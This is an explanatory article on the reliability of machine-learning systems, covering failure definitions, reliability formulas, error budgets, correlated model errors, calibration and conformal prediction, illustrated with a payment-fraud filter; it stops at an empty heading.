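# Reliability of machine-learning systems at scale, and where such systems should not be used

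## What a reliability claim says

A machine-learning system is a deployed product whose behaviour depends partly on a model fitted to data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Its output also depends on the surrounding software, the data feeds, any tools the model can call and the people who operate the system. Banks use such systems to screen payments, hospitals use them to read scans, and some cars use them to steer. Many make decisions faster and in greater numbers than people can check. According to FF News' *Mastercard supercharges consumer protection with gen AI*, Mastercard's scoring tool for banks handles 143 billion transactions a year, or roughly 4,500 a second.

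In engineering, reliability is the ability to keep doing a required job without failing. The US military gave the word its modern sense in the 1940s, and engineers applied it over the following decades to vacuum tubes, radar sets and electronic components. Machine-learning researchers later adopted the term, along with some assumptions that don't suit machine-learning systems. Anyone deciding whether to trust such a system, or whether to exclude machine learning from a field, first needs to know what a maker commits to by claiming that a system is reliable.

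A machine-learning payment filter might have 100 milliseconds to approve or block each card payment. The payments company Stripe runs one called Radar, which weighs more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and answers in under 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. Only about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so a filter that approved everything would be right about 99.9% of the time and stop no fraud. A claim of 99.9% accuracy is therefore not useful by itself.

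### The classical definition

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines reliability as an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval" and "under given conditions". NIST took this wording from an international standard. The same wording appears in *reliability of an item* (2023), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary. According to the entry's notes, the time interval may be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, as long as the unit is clear. The conditions include the item's mode of operation, stress, environment and maintenance.

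CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticises NIST's wording for not specifying what performing "as required" means or which "given conditions" count. For the payment filter, even the first is hard to specify. A filter that blocks every payment meets a requirement that no fraud gets through, and one that approves every payment meets a requirement that no honest customer is refused. A usable requirement therefore needs a limit for each kind of mistake, and the effect of those limits depends on how rare fraud is. Stripe says Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. In a million payments, that is about 1,000 honest customers refused, roughly equal to the number of fraudulent payments.

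A single measure does not describe a system's reliability well. A Stanford team funded by CSET scored more than 500 image-recognition models on five measures of reliability, including accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data and how well the model's stated confidence matched its results. Most changes to training that improved one measure did little for the rest. The main exception was pre-training, which means starting from a model already trained on a broader task. An average can also hide the pattern of mistakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy does not distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. An operator can assign the tasks a system gets wrong to a person only if the failures are predictable.

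NIST seems to have accepted that it cannot specify the missing details centrally. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST's August 2026 draft on evaluation gives organisations a method for building their own assessments rather than a set of one-size-fits-all tests.

### Faults, errors and failures

The definition also depends on the word "failure". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the usual reference for the term, distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

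Suppose a data feed starts sending amounts in cents to a payment filter that expects euros. This is a fault, and it stays dormant until a payment arrives through that feed. The model then receives a €40 purchase as €4,000, which is an error. If the model blocks the customer's purchase, that is a failure. If the model approves the purchase because everything else about it looks ordinary, the error does no harm and probably goes unnoticed. A component's failure can also be a fault in the larger system that contains it.

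Sources define "error" and "fault" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a later standard in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is how that error shows up in the software. This nearly reverses the earlier order of the two terms. "Failure" means roughly the same thing in both usages.

Two details in Avižienis and colleagues' definition of failure matter for machine learning. They count a late answer as a failure even if its content is right, so a payment filter that reaches the correct verdict after 300 milliseconds has failed if the verdict was due sooner. They also judge failure by the system's purpose rather than its specification, so a system can meet its specification and still fail because the specification was wrong. Engineers call checking a system against its specification verification, and checking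 it against its purpose validation. Avižienis and colleagues accept that judging by purpose makes failures open to dispute, and that people may recognise a failure only afterwards, from its consequences.

### Availability, safety, security and robustness

Availability is a system's readiness to give correct service at a given moment, while reliability is the continuity of correct service over a period of time. A service that fails for one second in every hour is available 99.97% of the time but never runs for a full hour without failing. In advertising, availability often means only that the machine is switched on. Visa offers a payment-authorisation product with 99.999% uptime, or about five minutes of outage a year, but a fraud filter could match that figure while approving every stolen card. *ISO 25010*, a standard for software quality, makes availability a component of reliability, while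 Avižienis and colleagues list the two as separate attributes.

Safety concerns harm to people, property or the environment, and a system can do harm while working exactly as specified. A payment filter that correctly applies a rule to block all purchases from a region with a surge in fraud may leave travellers there unable to pay for a hotel or medicine. Khlaaf argues strongly against AI developers who treat "the system does what we intended" as a definition of safety. Security means protecting the system from people who might attack it. A filter with an excellent record on ordinary traffic may still have poor security if a thief can copy the model and test purchases on the copy until one gets through. NIST uses "robustness" to mean maintaining a level of performance across varied circumstances. A filter that works well for most of the year but fails badly in the week before Christmas is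 reliable under narrow conditions but not robust.

### Putting a number on it

Reliability becomes a quantity once it is a probability. In IEC's *reliability* (2015), R(t) is the probability that an item performs as required from time zero to time t under given conditions, usually on the assumption that it was working at the start. The simplest model for R(t) assumes a constant failure rate, written λ (lambda): in any short interval an item that is still working has the same chance of failing, however long it has already run. Divide the period t into n short slices. The chance of failing in one slice is about λt/n, so the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices shrink, this approaches

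R(t) = exp(−λt).

If λ = 0.0001 failures per hour and a run lasts 1,000 hours, then λt = 0.1 and R = exp(−0.1), about 0.905, so the item has roughly a 90% chance of finishing the run without a failure. The mean time to failure is 1/λ, here 10,000 hours. The chance of lasting that long is exp(−1), about 37%, and half of such items fail before 6,931 hours, though people often misread the mean as a lifespan that most items will reach. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of its engineering statistics handbook, recommends the model for the long middle of a product's life, after early defects have appeared and before anything wears out.

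Software does not wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli point out that its faults are present from the first day and that a program is either correct or incorrect, so a failure rate seems meaningless. They answer that the randomness comes from the program's inputs. These are unpredictable, and some of them trigger a fault, so failures occur at irregular times even though the program never changes.

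If each input has probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With K inputs an hour for t hours, n equals Kt, and for small p the chance is approximately 1 − exp(−Kpt). This is the constant-rate model again, with λ = Kp. The same formula underlies Butler and Finelli's argument about how much testing a very low failure rate demands. A payment filter that processes one payment a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong has λ = 3.6 failures an hour, and its chance of an hour without failure is below 3%. For a system like that, "no failure in a given time" is an unrealistic requirement. It makes more sense to measure exposure (the amount of use over which failures are counted) in decisions, and to set a limit on failures per decision.

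Khlaaf objects to measuring software failures as if they were random breakdowns. She argues that they are systematic, since each has a definite cause that only a design change will remove, and that measuring them this way is infeasible and draws attention away from the design. She is right that the cause is systematic. If a deterministic filter fails on a payment, it will fail again when it receives the same payment in the same state. Butler and Finelli do not deny this, because their p measures how often such payments arrive. Khlaaf's objection does establish that p depends on both the program and its inputs, so moving the filter to another country changes p even if the code stays the same.

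The constant-rate model also assumes that failures arrive independently, which is not always true in the field. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 disengagements, occasions when a self-driving test car left autonomous mode, from four companies on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. If failures were independent at a given rate per mile, the variance of the monthly counts would be about equal to their mean. The variance was close to the mean for Cruise and Zoox, but twice the mean for Waymo and three times the mean for Pony AI. Once Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra scatter, Waymo's apparent improvement of about 2% a month could no longer be distinguished from zero. Payment fraud probably departs from independence at least as much, since attackers who find a gap tend to use it many times in an afternoon.

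### What machine learning changes

Butler and Finelli could call a program correct or incorrect because they had a specification to compare it with. Nobody can write a rule that marks every fraudulent payment and no honest one, so engineers train a model on past payments whose outcomes are known. The requirement is then usually a rate over many payments. Blocking a single honest payment is still a failure, but there may be no fault that anyone can find and repair.

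Engineers also do not fully know what the model has learned. Stripe's team once added an input that marked whether a business was currently under a distributed fraud attack. It helped less than they had hoped because the model was already picking up the pattern from other inputs, which nobody had expected. This surprise was harmless, but a harmful one would also have gone unnoticed until payments started going wrong.

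For p to be constant, Butler and Finelli also needed the stream of inputs to hold steady. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) distinguishes several ways it can change. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as when more purchases come from abroad. In concept drift, the relation between input and right answer changes, so that a kind of purchase that used to be innocent now signals fraud. Data corruption, such as the feed with cents in place of euros, can be hard for an automatic detector to distinguish from drift, but retraining on corrupted data makes matters worse. Stripe saw fraud move from mostly stolen cards towards a mix that includes rapid card testing. Responding to such changes takes time. *When to Retrain* (2026) describes a fraud model whose error rate climbs 5% in an afternoon, and notes that the stale model stays in use until its replacement is live.

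NIST's handbook offers a partial remedy for a changing failure rate, which is to treat the rate as constant within each week or month and add up the periods. If λ is 0.0001 per hour for 500 hours and 0.0003 for the next 500, the exponent is −(0.05 + 0.15) = −0.20, and R is about 0.819, compared with 0.905 if λ had stayed at 0.0001. The method works only if someone measures the rate in each period.

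Reliability claims are harder to make about systems that change often. Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* describes a system that trains and evaluates new models every day. If a company also put a new model into service every night, no version would run for 1,000 hours, so a probability of running for 1,000 hours without failure would not describe any version in use.

### The three parts of a valid claim

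Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions, and provides evidence. Each of these requirements is harder to meet than it sounds.

The definition of failure has to cover unacceptable conduct, including unauthorised actions and breaches of privacy, as well as wrong answers. It should count it as a success when the system justifiably declines to decide a doubtful case and passes it to a person. The definition also has to apply to the whole system, because the outcome can be wrong even when no single component appears to have failed. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The same problem arises in medicine. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) cites a warning in clinical-trial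 guidelines that, if the instructions for using an AI tool are unclear, nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the tool made the error.

Operating conditions are the stated users, inputs, environment and connected tools for which the claim holds. The same medical guidelines recommend minimum quality requirements for the input data. Khlaaf borrows the idea of an operational design domain from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a car is designed to behave properly. Khlaaf argues that without such a domain, a general-purpose model has too many risks to assess.

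Evidence means tests before release together with monitoring and incident records afterwards. With invented figures, a claim for the payment filter could look like this:

| Part | Payment filter |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | Blocking a legitimate payment (limit: 1 in 1,000 legitimate payments); approving a fraudulent one (limit: 1 in 4 fraudulent payments); answering after 100 milliseconds (limit: 1 in 10,000 payments) |
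| Operating conditions | Online purchases in euros, at most 2,000 a second, all data feeds working, fraud between 0.5 and 2 per 1,000 payments |
| Evidence | Outcomes of 50 million payments over six weeks, for one named model version and its current data feeds |

Stripe's published figure, a rate for wrongful blocks, covers part of the first row. The article doesn't give a rate for missed fraud, the period the figure covers, or how Stripe established that a blocked payment was legitimate. Any operator would find legitimacy hard to establish, because a blocked payment never completes. The operator has to rely on other evidence, such as customer complaints or the outcomes of a small share of risky payments that it deliberately lets through.

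The evidence row has another weakness. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence holds only while the system and its conditions stay materially the same, and that after a change to the model, its data or its tools, whatever the change affects must be retested. A new model goes into service every night, so six weeks of outcomes come from 42 different filters. They suggest treating each retraining as a repair, as reliability engineers treat a replaced part, and tracking the failure rate from version to version. The claim is then about the retraining procedure more than any one model, and it depends on the assumption that tonight's model will resemble the earlier ones.

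## Reliability in real time and at large volume

Engineers who run large online services set service-level objectives. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines one as a target value or range for something the operator measures, such as the share of requests that get a correct answer within a time limit. The target is rarely zero failures. If it is 99.9%, the other 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the operator accepts in advance.

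Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its handbook on running services, explains why the company doesn't aim for 100% reliability. Each further improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before, and someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a 99.99% service from a 99.999% one. The point about phones applies less to a payment filter, because a customer who retries a wrongly blocked payment will probably be refused again, whereas a page that failed to load will often load on a second try.

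### Spending the error budget

A 99.9% availability objective allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage in a 30-day month, according to Google's *Availability Table*. An outage that affects half of all requests could last twice as long. Google mostly counts requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always running. A service that receives a million requests in the month can fail 1,000 of them and still meet the objective.

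Developers may keep releasing new versions while some budget remains. Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), written for an imaginary online game, has the team stop all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent bugs once failures over the preceding four weeks exceed the budget. The freeze lasts until the service is back within its objective. Changes cause roughly 70% of outages by Thurgood's count, so the freeze removes the main source of new failures. A rolling window like this four-week one also avoids a problem with budgets that reset each calendar month. Under a monthly budget, a team that exceeds it on day 1 stays frozen for the whole month, while a team that exceeds it on day 28 may not have to delay anything (Google Cloud, 2018).

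A freeze works for software that stays as good as it was when nobody changes it, but a fraud filter gets worse because fraud changes. Thurgood's policy treats data changes as releases, so an operator who applied it literally to a payment filter would stop retraining the model and let it become outdated. Going back to an earlier model has the same drawback. The operator probably has to exempt routine retraining from the freeze, although retraining is itself a common source of faults.

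### From one decision to 100 million

A small error rate has different consequences at different volumes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a model's probability of failure, p, as the long-run share of wrong responses when inputs arrive as they would in use. With K inputs per unit of time, the constant-rate model then gives the chance of at least one failure in time t as

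P(t) = 1 − exp(−Ktp).

Suppose the payment filter makes 100 million decisions a day, or about 1,157 a second, and wrongly blocks 0.1% of payments. Ktp is about 1.16 for one second, so the chance of at least one wrongful block in that second is 69%. Over four seconds, the chance is 99%. Over a day, the filter wrongly blocks 100,000 payments, affecting roughly 100,000 people if few are blocked twice. For a 50% chance of a day without a wrongful block, p would have to fall to about 1 in 144 million.

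For failures this common, the expected number, Ktp, is more useful to an operator than P(t), which is practically 1. P(t) is useful for failures that should never happen. If one decision in 10 billion exposed a customer's card details to a stranger, the chance of an exposure would be about 1% on any day and 97% over a year. Both figures assume that failures are independent. If failures come in bursts, the expected number stays the same, but more days pass without a failure and the days with failures have more of them.

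At 100 million decisions a day, a 99.9% objective allows 3 million failures in 30 days. Either a 43-minute outage or 100,000 wrongful blocks a day would use up that allowance. Google asks its service owners whether a constant low rate of failure or an occasional full outage would do more damage. For payments, the constant rate may be worse. Engineers notice an outage within minutes, and it affects whoever is shopping at the time. Wrongful blocks can continue for months and fall repeatedly on the same people, because a model that scores one of a traveller's purchases as risky will probably score the next one the same way.

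### Deadlines and slow outliers

When the filter misses its deadline, the payment system has to decide without it. If it approves by default, the payment goes through unchecked, and if it refuses by default, an honest customer may lose a purchase. At 100 million payments a day, even 1 late decision in 10,000 affects 10,000 payments daily.

This problem doesn't show up in average response times. A server that usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a full second once in every 100 requests has an average of about 20 milliseconds, well within a 100-millisecond limit. Suppose the filter queries 100 such servers at once and has to wait for the slowest. If the servers slow down independently, the chance that all 100 are quick is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of payments are late. If they all slowed down at the same moments, only 1% would be late. With independent slowdowns, keeping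 late payments to 1 in 10,000 would require each server to be slow only about once in a million requests.

An operator can avoid the wait by letting the filter decide with whatever information has arrived. Response times then improve, but some decisions get worse because they are based on less evidence, and a chart of response times doesn't show this.

### A fast, available filter that decides badly

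A filter can meet every target for uptime and speed while its decisions get worse. Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the filter misses a quarter of the fraud, or 25,000 payments a day. Thieves then change their methods, and the filter starts to miss half, or 50,000 a day. Every payment still gets an answer within 100 milliseconds, so the extra misses don't count against an error budget based on uptime and speed. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.875% to 99.85%.

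O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on the experience of Google engineers, warns that ordinary monitoring doesn't show how good a model is. In one of its examples, the live system reads a postcode as a cost. The system keeps answering, and the damage is hard to detect. Many machine-learning outages in Google's large services came from new models that were worse than the old ones or incompatible with the surrounding software. After these incidents the teams practised going back to the previous model, and could then undo a bad release within an hour, provided somebody noticed it was bad.

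The guide recommends that engineers test each new model on a hand-picked set of queries with known right answers. This would probably catch the postcode mistake, but it would not catch the thieves' new method, because the set contains only kinds of payment that somebody already understood.

To measure the filter's decisions directly, the operator needs to know which payments were fraudulent. A fraudulent payment that the filter approved looks like any other until the cardholder notices the charge and disputes it, often weeks later. If a full count takes six weeks, the filter in the example lets through about a million additional fraudulent payments before the operator has complete figures for the day the trouble began. Early reports give some warning, but they undercount fraud in recent payments, so the newest model tends to look like the best one. A fairer comparison uses payments of the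 same age, for instance by counting only the fraud that customers reported within seven days of paying, for both this month's payments and last month's. This works only if customers keep reporting at the same speed.

When the filter blocks a payment, the operator can't observe whether it would have turned out to be fraudulent. In the example, the filter blocks about 175,000 payments a day, of which 100,000 are legitimate, but the operator sees only the total. Complaints undercount the legitimate ones because many customers just use another card, so letting a random sample through is more dependable. If the operator released 1% of blocked payments, or 1,750 a day, about 1,000 would turn out to be legitimate and 750 fraudulent. One day's sample would put the legitimate share of blocked payments at 57%, give or take about two percentage points. Sampling at this rate would let through 750 additional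 frauds a day, and the operator would still wait weeks for the results. Without such a sample, later models also perform worse, because their training data contain no outcomes for the kinds of payment that earlier models blocked.

Thurgood's policy requires a team to work on reliability if errors it misclassified would otherwise have used up the budget. A wrongful block delivered in 50 milliseconds is such an error, because the monitoring system records it as a success. Operators could set a separate budget for decisions, but the freeze would work poorly there, because an operator who installs a new model every night will have replaced the faulty one long before it is certain that the budget has been exceeded.

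### Correlated errors

Engineers usually protect a service against failure by running several copies of it. This helps when a machine breaks, but it doesn't correct wrong decisions, because identical copies of a model give the same wrong answer to the same payment. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest payments, or 100,000 a day, three copies of it deciding by majority vote would still block all 100,000. Three filters with the same error rate but independent mistakes would wrongly block only about 3 payments in a million, or 300 a day.

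A language model can give different answers to the same question, but asking it several times hardly makes the result more reliable. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. When they sampled one model several times, the median correlation between its underlying judgments was 1.00, and a majority vote of three samples was barely better than a single sample.

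Correlation also limits averaging. If N estimates have equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation ρ (rho), the variance of their average is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times the variance of a single estimate. The average is therefore worth as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which applies this formula to repeated attempts at competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. However large N becomes, the result never exceeds 1/ρ, or 3.3 in this case. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the effect on rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates from one small model were typically worth 1.08 independent ones, and thirty from different models were worth 1.65.

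Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another, and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job. Since two good models will agree on right answers, the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the wrong answers matched. Among the 71 models, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design matched more often.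 So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and design, which weakens the case for combining the best models on the market.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same pattern in newer systems. When asked to judge which of two answers was better, three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula above, the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number measures the evidence in the votes and doesn't predict the majority's accuracy.

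A serious objection to such measurements is that two unrelated models will both tend to fail on hard questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data with an allowance for the difficulty of each question, and much of the excess agreement disappeared or even reversed. They also showed why this result isn't conclusive. Difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. Hossain and colleagues partly avoided this problem by estimating difficulty from a separate group of weaker models. The correlation among the leading models stayed the same on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. The dispute matters less to operators than to researchers, because if three filters all block the same honest customer, a vote among them won't help,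 whether they share a flaw or the case was hard.

When programs tend to fail together, how much voting still helps depends on the task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and let the programs vote on each output. Groups of five raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found a larger average improvement when they repeated a well-known 1986 experiment with 48 AI-written programs. In the original, 27 programmers had separately written the same missile-launch program. Two or more of the AI-written programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.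 Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, and many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake, which voting cannot correct when most of a group shares it.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

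Correlated errors also matter when nobody intends to combine the models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of such exclusion, and think critics have overstated the problem. In hiring, a job that one applicant doesn't get also goes to another, which partly offsets the loss. Payments have no fixed number of places, so if several banks buy similar filters, a customer they all refuse loses the purchase and nobody else gains.

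Before paying for a second or third filter, an operator can measure what it would add. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no method of choosing among several models' answers can be right when all of them are wrong, so the share of such cases limits accuracy. In a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that Chen calculated from the correlations between pairs of models. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that an operator should count joint failures directly, by running all the candidate filters on the same past payments. For payments that the current filter blocked, the operator can do this only if it let some of them through.

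## Reliability on unfamiliar data

Testing a filter on past payments shows how well it handles similar payments. Machine-learning researchers usually expect more of a reliable model. It should stay accurate when the data change, and report low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines reliability broadly, as a model's ability to represent its own uncertainty, generalise to new situations, and adapt to new data from a few examples. The paper tested image and language models on 40 datasets, and required a single model to do well on all the tasks in its field without special adjustment for each one.

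The engineers' definition, as NIST words it, limits a claim of reliability to "given conditions", whereas Tran and colleagues were most interested in what happens outside the conditions of training.

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Covariate shift and concept drift are two kinds. Tran and colleagues describe two more, with the example of a model that recognises dog breeds. In subpopulation shift, the new data come from only part of the original range, such as only terriers. In semantic shift, the new input belongs to none of the model's categories, such as a coyote. Any breed the model named would be wrong, so the best it can do is flag the picture as outside its categories.

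### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right. Researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort decisions into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

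Here n_b is the number of decisions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a filter judges 1,000 suspicious payments:

| Bin | Payments | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 95% | 91% | 4 points | 2.0 |
| Middle | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| Low | 200 | 60% | 65% | 5 points | 1.0 |

The ECE is 6 percentage points. The gap between overall average confidence (83.5%) and overall accuracy (79.5%) is only 4 points, because the filter is overconfident in two bins and underconfident in the third, and these errors partly cancel.

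### Coverage and error

A model can also abstain, which means passing the case to a person or a simpler rule. Coverage is the share of cases it decides itself. If the filter in the table decides all 1,000 payments, it gets 205 wrong, or 20.5%. If it abstains on the low bin, coverage falls to 80% and the error rate to 16.9%. If it decides only the high bin, coverage is 50% and the error rate is 9%.

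Somebody still has to decide the other 500 payments. For one of their measures, Tran and colleagues assume that an oracle, someone who is always right, decides them, which would leave 45 errors in the whole 1,000. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time would add 100 errors, for a total of 145. That is still fewer than 205, but a much smaller improvement than an oracle would bring.

Good abstention depends more on the order of the confidence values than on the values themselves. A payment filter that overstated every confidence value by exactly 5 points would be badly calibrated, but an operator who set aside the half of payments with the lowest confidence would still set aside the same ones.

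### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's output to produce a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. If the operator chooses a 90% target, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. In the simplest version, the operator takes 999 past cases with known answers that were not used in training. Each case gets a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction, such as one minus the probability the model gave to that answer. The operator takes the 900th smallest score as a threshold. For a new case, the set includes every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

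The proof assumes that the new case is like the old ones. The score of its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in 900 of those places it is at or below the threshold. The method works even with a poor model, but the sets will be large. A set containing both "fraudulent" and "legitimate" is always correct but gives the operator no information.

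The assumption behind "like the old ones" is exchangeability, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains informally as every ordering of the data being equally likely. For two coin tosses, according to *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), it requires only that heads-then-tails is as likely as tails-then-heads. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, since tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable even though each head makes further heads more likely.

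Drift breaks the assumption because the order of the data then matters, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out. If thieves change their methods and a quarter of the new scores land above the old threshold, coverage, or how often the set contains the right answer, is only 75%. Mathematicians can bound the loss, and according to *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026), coverage depends on how much the distribution of the data changes when the new case trades places with an old one. This change is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An operator can't calculate this distance for a fraud method that nobody has labelled yet. Giving recent cases more weight can help with drift, but the most recent payments don't have confirmed outcomes yet.

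Even when the data have not shifted, conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the same coverage for every individual case without further assumptions. When fraud is rare, a procedure that labels every payment "legitimate" would easily meet a 90% coverage target while missing every fraud. An operator can partly fix this by setting a separate threshold for fraud, using only past frauds.

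### Five measures of 500 models

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023), the CSET-funded Stanford study of more than 500 image models, tested whether these properties occur together. The three tasks were identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, and finding breast cancer in microscope images of lymph tissue. Each task included a realistic shift in the data, such as images from new camera locations, later years, or hospitals absent from the training data.

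The researchers scored each model on its accuracy on familiar data, the share of that accuracy it kept on shifted data, the share it kept when an attacker slightly altered the images, its calibration, and its detection of foreign inputs. Two of these measures are easier to score well on than they sound. A model that is right half the time on both familiar and shifted data gets a perfect 1 for robustness to shift, while one that falls from 90% to 81% gets 0.9. The foreign inputs were mostly random noise and images from unrelated tasks, such as slides of lymph tissue shown to a wildlife model. Detecting these is easier than detecting a new kind of fraud, which looks much more like an ordinary payment than lymph tissue looks like an animal.

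The five measures were nearly unrelated. After the researchers controlled for the type of training, differences in one measure explained less than a fifth of the differences in the other for most pairs. A buyer who knows a model's accuracy therefore knows little about its calibration. The main exception was that models more robust to shift also tended to be better calibrated.

In the paper, starting from a pre-trained model improved robustness to shift, calibration and detection, and raised the best average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.08. Adding altered copies of the training images raised it by about as much, and combining several models raised it by 0.12, although adding a fifth model to four helped little. These results are more mixed than CSET's conclusion that most changes to training helped only one measure and that pre-training was the main exception. According to CSET's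 summary, altered images gave no clear gain in calibration, but Corso and colleagues found their largest gain there.

Some changes had a narrow effect. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to correct its confidence, improved calibration but did not change the other measures. Training on deliberately attacked images was the only method that consistently made models harder to attack. Several methods designed to make models robust to shift did not consistently do so.

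### Underspecification

One explanation for these weak relationships is underspecification. Many different models can fit the training data and pass the usual test equally well, and an arbitrary detail of the training process determines which one the engineers get. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days the person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, but also if β = 0.45 and D = 4. Early case counts can't distinguish the two epidemics, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first and about 12% at the peak of the second.

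The researchers then trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A larger, pre-trained model averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but its copies still varied much more on pixelated and low-contrast images than on ordinary ones.

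Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new type.

With underspecification, some copies of a model are fine, but engineers can't tell which ones from the usual test. A flaw in the data is a different problem. Some skin-cancer models learned to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, because the marks predicted cancer in the training images. Any model trained to score well on those images would tend to use the marks. With underspecification, a filter that is retrained every night could have the same test score on Monday and Tuesday but respond differently to a new fraud method, so it is less safe to assume that tonight's model will resemble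 the earlier ones. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model on deliberately changed or unusual inputs, though these only cover changes that somebody thought of.

### Two hard cases

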